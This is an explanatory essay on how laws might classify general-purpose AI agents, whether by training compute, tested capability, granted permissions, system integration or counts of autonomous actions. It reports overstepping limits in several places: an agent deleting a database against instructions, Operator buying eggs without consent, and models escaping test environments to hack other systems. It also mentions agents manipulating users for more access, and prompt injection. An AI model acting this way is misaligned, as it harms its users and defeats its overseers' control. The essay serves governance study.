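# Classifying general-purpose AI agents for control: model capability, granted permissions or system integration

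## What an AI agent is and what a legal classification decides

A general-purpose AI agent is a software system that uses a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, to pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company database. Many such systems can use the same model. One can help a student with chemistry homework, another can repair a bank's software, and a third can choose targets for an armed force.

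Governments that want to restrict some AI agents, through licensing, prior approval or prohibition, need a rule for deciding which ones the restriction covers. The rule has to depend on some fact, the *trigger*: what the model can do, what its operator has authorised it to do, what larger system it belongs to, or what its makers designed it for. A system that meets one of these triggers often does not meet another, so laws with different triggers will cover different systems, even when they are meant to prevent the same danger.

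### The parts of an agent

Every agent contains a model, which is essentially a large file of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the generality of such models to how developers train them. A program for scoring loan applicants learns from past cases with known outcomes and does only that job. A language model learns to fill in missing words across huge amounts of ordinary text, and the resulting internal representation is useful for drafting a contract, writing a children's story or finding a software bug. Customers can then adapt the model by instructing it or training it a little further, and its builders need not know how or why.

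A model alone only returns text. The software around it, which most engineers now call the harness, makes it an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, planning the next step, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. A harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model returns a line of text that names a tool and a file to open. The harness opens the file and passes its contents to the model. The model returns an edit, the harness applies it and reruns the test, and the cycle continues until the test passes or the harness reaches its step limit. Because the harness carries out every action, it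 is a natural place for an approval checkpoint, where a person must agree before an action goes ahead.

Engineers have not settled the vocabulary. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop, and "scaffold" for the additional software that supplies tools, memory and other services. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction, on the ground that running harnesses keep rebuilding the scaffold's contents. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model. The closest the US government has come to a definition is in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It describes an agent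 system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for discretionary actions, and it excludes chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously. The broad sense of "harness", everything around the model, is enough for legal purposes.

Tools usually reach other software through an API, a fixed set of requests that a service will accept. To log in, the agent needs what New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes as temporary credentials or tokens. The service checks these and allows the agent to read only, or to write as well. What an agent can do therefore depends on settings in at least two places, the harness and the connected service, and different organisations may control them. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model or the finished system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system.

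### One model in four deployments

Take a single model, with identical weights, in four settings:

- (a) a chat assistant without tools, which can only answer the person typing;
- (b) a coding agent on an isolated test machine, free to write and run programs there but with no connection to anything else;
- (c) an agent with write access to an electricity utility's control system, so that it can change the settings of equipment as well as read them;
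- (d) an agent inside a military targeting system.

*Capability* is what a system can do if someone gives it the means. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, calls this "absolute" capability. Its example is a trained model in cold storage, which has the absolute capability to work as a chatbot even though nobody can chat with it until someone loads it onto a computer. The paper distinguishes this from "contextual" capability, which is what the system can do right now with what it has, and "reachable" capability, which also includes what it could do after obtaining further means for itself. For example, adding two six-digit numbers is within the reachable capability of a model that cannot do the sum itself but can browse the web to find a calculator.

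An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for acting on the world, such as internet access or a payment account. A *permission* is an authorisation to use a given tool, credential, dataset or action. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the example of a social media account to show that an agent can have one without the other. An agent may have technical access to the site and read posts there without being permitted to publish. Another agent may have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it has no connection to the site.

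*Integration* means building an agent into a larger system so that the system's functions depend on the agent or follow its directions. The literature has no single word for this. Sharkey and colleagues treat integration into the wider world as one kind of affordance, while Stix and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean the combination of an environment and a use. Stix and colleagues compare a system that transcribes archived documents for the military with one in active use for targeting. Both are in a military environment, but only the targeting system is high-stakes. "The army uses it" is therefore a poor description of deployment (d), because it leaves out the function that the agent performs.

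Each of the four can change while the others stay fixed, as the utility in deployment (c) shows. If the provider puts a stronger model behind the same harness, capability rises. If a technician connects a network link that the agent already had authority to use, the agent gains an affordance. If an administrator changes the agent's credential from read-only to write, its permissions grow. If the control-room staff stop making their own load-balancing plan and follow the agent's instead, integration deepens, even though no one has changed the code or settings.

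The range of actions an agent is permitted to take is also a bad guide to the harm it could cause. The coding agent in (b) may do anything on its test machine, but the worst it can do is ruin that machine. The targeting agent in (d) might be permitted only to rank possible targets for an officer to approve, yet people could die because of a bad ranking.

Capability is harder to separate out than the rest. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no skill at cyberattack by itself may acquire some when its standing instructions include the manual for attack software. Reid and colleagues note that memory and planning modules can improve the same model's performance. A test of the model alone can therefore understate what the agent can do, because the model's capability and the system's capability are different quantities.

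Drafters can also be misled by terms that papers use differently. Stix and colleagues treat the ability to run code as an affordance that somebody grants. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists executing code as a capability and uses "affordances" for the system's components and design. A statute that regulated "capabilities" without defining them would cover access to a code interpreter under the framework's usage but not under Stix and colleagues' usage.

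### What a legal class does

Placing a system in a legal class has an effect only through the duties that the law attaches to the class, and some of these duties are much heavier than others.

The law can require a licence for products in a particular class. Under the US arms-export rules in *General Policies and Processes* (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), a company must get State Department approval before it exports a defense article, unless an exemption applies. A manufacturer of defense articles must also register with the department, even if it exports nothing.

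An AI system's legal class can determine whether it must be checked before sale or is banned. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act prohibits some AI practices and requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many will not be high-risk. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

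The lightest consequence of a legal classification is a duty to report. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control.

The heavier the legal duty, the more precise its trigger must be. A reporting duty that covers some harmless systems creates paperwork for their owners, whereas a ban or an export licence requirement with the same error rate can close a market.

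Legislators have six main candidates for the trigger, and the four deployments fare differently under each.

| Trigger | The fact that counts | Effect on the four deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much calculation went into training the model | Same answer for all four |
| Tested capability | How the model performs on tests of dangerous skills | Same answer for all four, if the tests cover the model alone |
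| Design purpose | What the makers built the item to do | The model has no special purpose; the finished targeting agent in (d) does |
| Permissions | Which tools, credentials and actions the agent may use | Catches (c); catches (d) only if the agent may do more than advise |
| Integration | Which larger system depends on the agent or follows its directions | Catches (c) and (d) |
| User and end use | Who receives the item, and what for | Catches (d); catches (c) if the law names utilities or grid control |

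Classifying by training compute or tested capability gives all four deployments the same result, because they use the same model. That is appropriate if the model's skills are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. But if the danger comes from the connection to the grid or the weapon, a rule that covers the power station will also burden homework help. A provider knows its training compute and test results before release, whereas the deployer determines permissions and integration when it sets up the system, and can change them the next day.

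### How export control is organised

Export control law has sorted ordinary technology from military technology for longer than any other body of law, and in the United States it rests on two lists. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), whose Munitions List (USML) covers defense articles, defense services and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List (CCL). Many items under the EAR are "dual-use", which BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* explains as having civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover all items in the United States and all American-origin items anywhere, apart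 from published software and information, goods under another agency's exclusive control and a few other exclusions. Items subject to the EAR but not on the CCL are labelled EAR99, and being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that an exporter needs a licence. Item-based controls depend on what is exported, whoever buys it. The ITAR are strictly item-based, and a note in eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* states that an article's intended use after export, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor. End-use controls depend on what the item will be used for. Under one EAR rule, certain foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain a specified American chip come under American jurisdiction if they are going to a facility in certain countries and there is knowledge that the facility will use them to make advanced chips.

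General-purpose parts are the hard case for an item-based system. A bolt or a processor is the same object in a tractor and in a missile, so inspecting it will not reveal its intended use. Controlling all such parts would obstruct civilian trade, but controlling none would let a buyer assemble a weapon from uncontrolled pieces. Under the ITAR, as eCFR sets out, a listed defense article stays under control after someone builds it into an unlisted product. For an unlisted part that goes into a weapon, much depends on catch-all entries for parts "specially designed" for listed items, a defined term with its own exclusions. In doubtful cases the State Department decides, after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments, and it weighs the article's form, fit, function and performance along with the history of its design and use. The department may also designate an article that matches the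 performance capabilities of something already on the Munitions List. The model in deployment (d) is a general-purpose part because its weights are identical to those behind the chat assistant in (a), and only the system around them is military.

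## The case for classifying by model capability

Supporters of classifying by capability argue that the law should apply to a model's weights because the same weights underlie both the chat assistant and the targeting agent. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and they do most of that work before any customer connects a model to anything. Thousands of deployers then build agents on these models, so a regulator would find it easier to examine the models than to keep up with all the agents. State legislators have mostly chosen to regulate developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws on advanced AI by the think tank CSIS, finds that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on model developers only.

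Permissions are also easy to change. An administrator can grant or withdraw write access for the utility's agent in deployment (c) in a minute or two. If that setting determined the agent's legal class, the class could change several times a day, and an inspector's finding from the morning might be wrong by the afternoon. The weights change only when somebody retrains the model.

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. The weights come with no permissions attached, and whoever runs them chooses the harness, tools and credentials. Developers lose control when they publish the weights, as Joe Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A law aimed at the developer therefore has to apply before publication, when there are no deployments to examine and the main evidence available is what the model can do.

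A model can contribute to other harms without any tools. The chat assistant in deployment (a) can only return text, so a rule based on permissions would put it in the lowest class. But if it can talk a novice through making a nerve agent, it can contribute to serious harm through text alone. The first catastrophic risk listed in the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a model that gives help, of a kind not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

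A model can also cause harm before anyone deploys it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of another bill, complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that AI companies set their own rules even as their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In such a case, no customer has granted the model any permissions, and it has used access that nobody meant it to have.

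These arguments are strongest when the concern is that a model will give out dangerous instructions or that its weights will be published. They are weaker when the danger lies in what an agent does, because its capability depends partly on the tools and instructions it is given after training, and the developer cannot test every harness a customer might build.

### Training compute as a proxy

Nobody can determine a model's skills by inspecting its weights, so most rules have used a proxy, *training compute*, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For a language model, engineers usually estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers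 can make this estimate before training begins, which is a large part of the measure's appeal to regulators.

The other part comes from research on scaling. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how compute came to be seen as the deciding factor in a model's capability. Researchers at Baidu found that performance improves predictably as models and datasets grow, and OpenAI extended the finding to the type of network behind today's language models. Later work on a family of models called Chinchilla showed how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. By then, compute alone seemed to indicate how advanced a model was. Reports of "emergent" abilities, which appear in large models and are hard to predict from small ones, gave officials a reason to fear a particular compute threshold and to want to know who was about to cross it.

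President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two complementary ways. The first definition described a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second was the threshold, which was to apply until the Commerce Department replaced it. Developers of models above it had to report to the government. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had replaced the threshold.

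By then the Commerce Department had adopted the same reporting threshold for export control. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule and issued on 15 January 2025, restricted exports of advanced chips by destination. It gave close allies easy access, refused countries of concern and set quotas for most others. It also added model weights to the Commerce Control List if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and the developer had not published them, so exporting such weights could require a licence. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The same threshold has since appeared in a draft Chinese export list.

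The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure and treats it as evidence of capability. Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The 400-billion-parameter model above would fall under the European presumption but outside both American rules.

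### Testing the capability itself

Current American policy no longer uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not mention training compute. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered, after consulting other officials.

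Developers can then ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Outsiders know very little about where the threshold lies. The agencies had until 1 August to set it. The Congressional Research Service's July report, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the order leaves the term undefined and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the agencies draw the criteria narrowly. On 13 October, Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published the framework and that nobody could say publicly which models it covered.

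Secrecy has a justification, because developers who knew the test could train for it and attackers could learn which skills the government worries about. But it also means that a company cannot work out its own legal position without asking, and no independent researcher can judge whether the threshold is sensible. The trigger is also narrower than the word "capability" suggests, since a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

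The arrangement may also be less voluntary than its label suggests. Conner's full title calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and the law firm HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Ten days after signing the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gives other developers good reason to cooperate.

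### The bills before Congress

Three proposals would create a mandatory system, but none is law. The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan and other co-sponsors, and in September the legislation tracker LegiScan still listed it as pending in committee. It combines compute and capability.

Under the July text, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, and a licensed outside verifier must also assess it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, counts roughly five companies in that tier and notes that basic transparency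 and reporting duties apply to any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. An earlier draft bill used revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the bill.

Compute determines which developers must assess their models, but the assessment itself concerns capability. A large developer must publish a framework that sets risk thresholds, assess whether each of its frontier models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and use the result in deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. A catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind.

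The bill also takes some account of deployment. It calls for a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the targeting agent in deployment (d), lawfully used by the US armed forces, would add nothing to its model's risk under that definition.

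The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which looks like a mistake. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also mentions only a power to increase it. The drafters presumably expected computing to get cheaper, so that ordinary models would eventually exceed 10²⁶ operations. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to take account of better algorithms, which could justify a lower threshold because they let a developer reach the same dangerous skill with fewer operations. If models with that skill started to appear at 10²⁵, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them. LawAI describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the statute sets a general definition and an agency writes and updates the technical one.

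Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to a Targeted News Service notice, Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December to target the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development.

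The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Celeste Maloy and Jacobs, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. CAISI could also require a company to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, so the draft treats tested capability and its proxies as alternative things to limit. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A separate part of the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability, like the incident reporting the sponsors also want, depends on a model's actions rather than its capabilities.

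### What a compute line misses

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, think all of these rules rest on the false belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the computing power behind it. They call this belief the "LLM mirage". Their best counterexample is the Ukrainian military's use of models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, which it runs in large numbers on modest hardware. Another is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

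Such systems fall far below the thresholds, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that training a small image detector takes 30 billion operations per image, and that it trains on 100,000 images 100 times each. The total is 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a threshold of 10²⁶ is more than 300 million times higher. Lowering the threshold enough to cover that detector would not solve the problem, because it would also cover a great many student projects.

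Adding a test of purpose to a compute threshold does not help either. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill in the AGORA database of AI laws, covered only models that had passed 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or designed for outputs in biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber operations. A small model built for chemical weapons would therefore not have been covered. Executive Order 14110 did better in one field, with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

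Gupta and Reddie also cite two Chinese language models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them on chips that complied with American export controls. This is good evidence against relying on chip controls, but weaker evidence against a threshold on training operations, because such a threshold applies to the number of operations, whichever chip performs them.

Their other complaint is that American policy has never settled what harm it is trying to prevent. Executive Order 14110 named chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers, but its trigger measured an input, and no rule gave a testable condition. Gupta and Reddie think this made the controls easy to bargain away. When Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, and did not have to show that any weapon had become less likely. In December 2025 the administration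 allowed Nvidia to sell high-end chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. A clear definition might not have stopped either decision, since administrations also reverse policies with clear aims, but it would have forced officials to say which danger they were accepting. The complaint has less force against the July FRONTIER Act, which gives figures for deaths and damage.

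### Their definition of weaponization, tested

Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to do physical, digital or psychological harm, to give one side an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", or to materially help bring about either. They include capability because intent is hard to prove and waiting for it prevents nothing. But the harmful effect must be immediate or achievable with cheap modification, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not count.

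The definition works well for the cases that prompted it. For example, it covers a drone's targeting model of any size, because an army is using the model to do harm.

The definition works less well for general-purpose models. Gupta and Reddie write that a system able to generate exploits for unknown software flaws is a weaponized capability by virtue of its performance, whatever its developer intended. A model that can do this meets the definition in all four deployments, including the chat assistant that helps with homework, because it can materially help an attacker with text alone. They also want the definition to exclude a large model in benign use when there is no credible misuse scenario, but a model that writes working exploits will nearly always have one. For the most capable models, the definition therefore gives the same result as a capability threshold and does not distinguish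 deployment in a power station from deployment in a classroom.

The exemption for crop monitoring is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on retraining being expensive, and by the arithmetic above a small detector costs very little to train. Once somebody publishes a suitable set of military images, a harmless detector may be cheap to convert to military use, and its legal status would then change because of a dataset its makers had never seen.

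The phrase about asymmetric advantage widens the definition, although Gupta and Reddie mean it to confine the definition to systems that could change the outcome of a war. The definition lists such an advantage as an alternative to causing harm, so the phrase adds systems that cause no direct harm and excludes nothing. Gupta and Reddie give logistics and intelligence analysis as examples of where it applies, and an agent that plans supply routes could qualify if it worked well enough.

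This is too broad to serve as a trigger for licensing. It works better as a specification for tests, which is mainly how Gupta and Reddie use it. They want benchmarks that require a model to do the dangerous task: design a new toxic molecule or a workable route to making one, write an exploit that runs in an isolated environment, or recognise targets through degraded sensors. They criticise an existing benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because it mostly measures knowledge, and a model can answer questions about chemical precursors without being able to plan a synthesis. Executive Order 14409 partly matches their proposal by making tested performance the trigger. However, they would assign the testing to CAISI, with transparent methods and only narrow redactions for security, while the order assigns it to an intelligence agency and classifies the process.

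### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still keep the thresholds. Thorough testing takes skilled people, secure facilities and access to the model, and no government can do it for every model. Compute is easy to estimate, and the developer knows it before the model exists. On this view, passing 10²⁶ operations means only that a model is worth testing. The July FRONTIER Act and the European presumption, which a provider can contest, both work this way. Gupta and Reddie are closer to this position than their title suggests, because they would keep thresholds and have officials update them when tests show that less hardware is enough.

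The reply also partly addresses their worry that rules based on compute favour large companies, because large companies can afford reports, secure facilities and evaluators and small laboratories cannot. The July bill places its heaviest duties on about five companies, all of which have spent at least $10 billion.

But a first filter allows errors to be corrected in only one direction. The later test can clear a large model that turns out to be harmless, but a dangerous small model never reaches the test, and its developer has no duty to look for the danger. The filter is sound as long as something else catches the dangerous small models. A rule about design may catch the purpose-built military ones, since a model trained to find missile launchers on destroyers has an obvious military purpose at any size. The more serious gap is a general-purpose model that falls just under the threshold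 but matches last year's dangerous models because its developer had better algorithms. A threshold that officials can raise but not lower does the most harm in this case.

Deployment (c) is a problem for both compute thresholds and capability tests, because they are based on the assumption that danger rises with skill. An agent with write access to a power grid can also cause a blackout because its model is too weak for the job, for example by misreading a sensor and opening the wrong breaker. That model could have been trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations and show no dangerous skills in any test.

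## The case for classifying by permissions and integration

Supporters of classifying by permissions and integration argue that an agent can damage only what it can reach. A weak model, for example, can black out a city only if somebody has connected it to the grid and authorised it to act there. Because a person usually decides what an agent can reach, supporters want the law to regulate that decision. The decision is a convenient trigger for regulation because an identifiable person or company makes it on a particular day, usually leaves a record of it, and can reverse it. A model's dangerous skills are a less convenient trigger because they sometimes surprise even the company that trained it.

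*The Loss of Control Playbook*, the 2025 guide by Stix and colleagues, describes two such incidents. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, spent $31 on a dozen eggs when its user, a Washington Post journalist, had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before buying anything. In both cases the agent acted against its instructions, and its access made the damage possible. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletion, whichever model the agent used.

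Stix and colleagues class these small harms as "deviations", too minor to count as loss of control. When they wrote, nothing had happened on the scale of the scenarios that worry them, such as large electricity outages. The claim that limits on access prevent catastrophes is therefore an extrapolation from cases like the eggs, but a reasonable one, because the mechanism does not depend on scale. An agent with no credential for the grid cannot change the grid's settings, however capable it is, unless it gets in some other way.

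### Access in the chain of causes

The causal framework that Sharkey and colleagues posted in January 2024 generalises this argument. They start from an AI system's effects on the world and work backwards. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its affordances, its capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do out of everything it could do). Capabilities depend on the network's internal structure, which develops through learning, and learning depends on compute and training data. A compute threshold therefore acts several causal steps before the harm, whereas a rule about access acts on affordances, which directly affect behaviour.

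Stix and colleagues take their definition of "affordance" from this framework. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of any proposal to widen a system's affordances. They use the term broadly to include tools and machinery, the safety filters around a model, whether the model learns by interacting with the real world during training, and how many people can use it. They count both releasing a product and publishing its weights as large increases in affordances.

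Access is also easier to establish than skill. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but as Sharkey and colleagues point out, behavioural tests cannot show conclusively that it lacks one. A regulator can read an agent's list of permissions in an afternoon and learn what it can access, provided that the list is accurate.

### The deployer's checklist

Stix and colleagues would prefer to work from capabilities, but researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what those capabilities consist of and how much of each is too much. Nobody knows how to assess capabilities in combination either, so a model just below the limit on two of them might be more dangerous than one that exceeds a single limit. The guide therefore concentrates on three things outside the model: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

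A deployer first considers whether the deployment context is high-stakes. It is if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure would set off others. Stix and colleagues give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. The deployer then works out how the system could fail and which connected systems would fail with it. For some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment whatever the benefits.

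The deployer next considers whether the task needs each affordance and what the agent could do with it, including things nobody wants. If the agent must have an affordance, permissions should narrow its use. For permissions, the guide borrows the principle of least privilege from computer security, which means granting no more access than the task requires. The deployer should also consider how much oversight each permission removes. An agent that is allowed to run any code on a machine can act without its user knowing, so in practice nobody is supervising it.

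The three parts affect one another. One question on the checklist is whether an affordance or permission would itself make the context high-stakes. If so, the deployer has to reassess the context.

The worked example is an agent that manages a personal email inbox, mostly newsletters and social events, so the context is not high-stakes. The proposed affordances are the email system, read access to a calendar, the internet and the user's files. The agent would be able to read, send and delete messages and download attachments. Internet access and permission to delete messages can be removed immediately. The agent does not need the internet to answer email, and archiving messages clears the inbox just as well as deleting them, and can be undone.

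The deployer keeps the remaining items in a reduced form. With access to all the user's files, the agent could attach a confidential document to a message, so the deployer can restrict it to one folder or have the user approve each message. The agent may see only the current email thread instead of the entire inbox, and a calendar that shows when the user is busy but not why. It may download PDFs but not other attachments. The deployer also decides whether the agent may ask for more access later. Being able to ask would make the agent more useful, but would also give it a chance to talk the user into something unwise.

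This is sensible advice, but it would be hard to turn into a legal class because it depends on what the task needs, and the deployer defines the task. A company that describes its agent's job as "managing the user's affairs" can justify nearly any permission. The example also leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an incoming message to hijack the agent. The omission doesn't weaken the argument, since a hijacked agent with few permissions can do less damage than one with many.

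The checklist also depends on model capability. One item is whether the system can manipulate its users into granting more access, and Stix and colleagues would have the deployer repeat the whole exercise when a more capable model replaces the old one. Their approach therefore has to complement capability-based ones, as they say it does.

### Counting the steps an agent takes alone

Write access matters more if an agent can use it many times before anyone checks. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes regulating agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out without human intervention. He is concerned about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and he begins by examining an assumption behind compute thresholds.

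Suppose that every possible agent *z* has a danger score *g*(*z*), which nobody knows, and that an agent is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Suppose too that there is some measure of the distance *d* between two agents, and that their danger scores never differ by more than that distance:

|*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*₀)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *z*₀)

If experience has shown an agent *z*₀ to be safe with a margin of ε, so that *g*(*z*₀) ≤ −ε, then any agent within a distance ε of it has a score of at most −ε + ε = 0 and is also acceptable. A compute threshold is one application of this reasoning, where the distance is the difference in the base-10 logarithm of training operations and ε is 1. If models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations have proved safe with that margin, then models trained with up to 10²⁵ are acceptable, whatever else differs between them.

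The assumption ignores every difference between agents except training compute. Two agents with the same training compute are at distance zero, so it treats them as equally dangerous, even if one searches through thousands of possible plans before it acts and the other answers at once. Osogami points out that much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation at the time of use. Better training methods also undermine the assumption. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method of further training that greatly improved a model's performance using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the original compute.

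Limiting computation at the time of use would not solve the problem. An agent can save the results of one search for use in a later one, or retrain its model on them so that it can later produce the same plan in a single step. Different people can also run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. If each run had a 1 per cent chance of finding a harmful shortcut, a hundred independent runs would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, even if no single run used much computation.

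Osogami would therefore regulate actions directly. An agent could take *T* actions in a row without human involvement once there was enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions were very safe. The count could be limited to actions with outside effects, such as commands to a machine or messages to people. Developers would have to exclude from the agent's permitted actions any that could be catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The developer or deployer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it.

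Classifying agents by their permitted actions has a stronger basis than a compute threshold. A sequence of *T* actions is a sequence of *T* − 1 actions plus one more. If the shorter sequence leaves the world in a normal state, and no permitted action is disastrous from a normal state, then the longer sequence is acceptable. No similar argument connects a model trained with 10²⁵ operations to any particular smaller model. But the evidence that these conditions hold would be very hard to collect. An agent with 20 permitted actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, so nobody can test them all, and an agent with an unusual goal may choose one that was never tested.

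Osogami leaves the state of the environment out of the measure because nobody can list every situation that might precede a global catastrophe. This omission is serious for the utility in deployment (c). Opening the same breaker may be harmless on a mild night but start a chain of failures in a heatwave, and the measure counts it as one action in both cases. A simple count also treats a thousand calendar entries like a thousand breaker operations, which is why Osogami wants separate limits for different types of agent. When several agents work together, he would count their actions jointly, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. He offers the measure as a baseline for further research and would keep training compute as one part of regulation.

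### Rules that attach to a product

Gardhouse and colleagues object to what they call "artifact-centric" regulation, which attaches duties to a model or system as it stands before anyone uses it. An agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, and these change after the product is on the market. If a customer gives an agent a new tool, the risk may rise sharply while the legal duties stay the same. They mainly criticise the EU's AI Act, but also the laws in California and New York, which base the heavier duties on characteristics of the developer. This approach avoids the problem of classifying the product, but it can miss a very capable agent that a small company builds or deploys.

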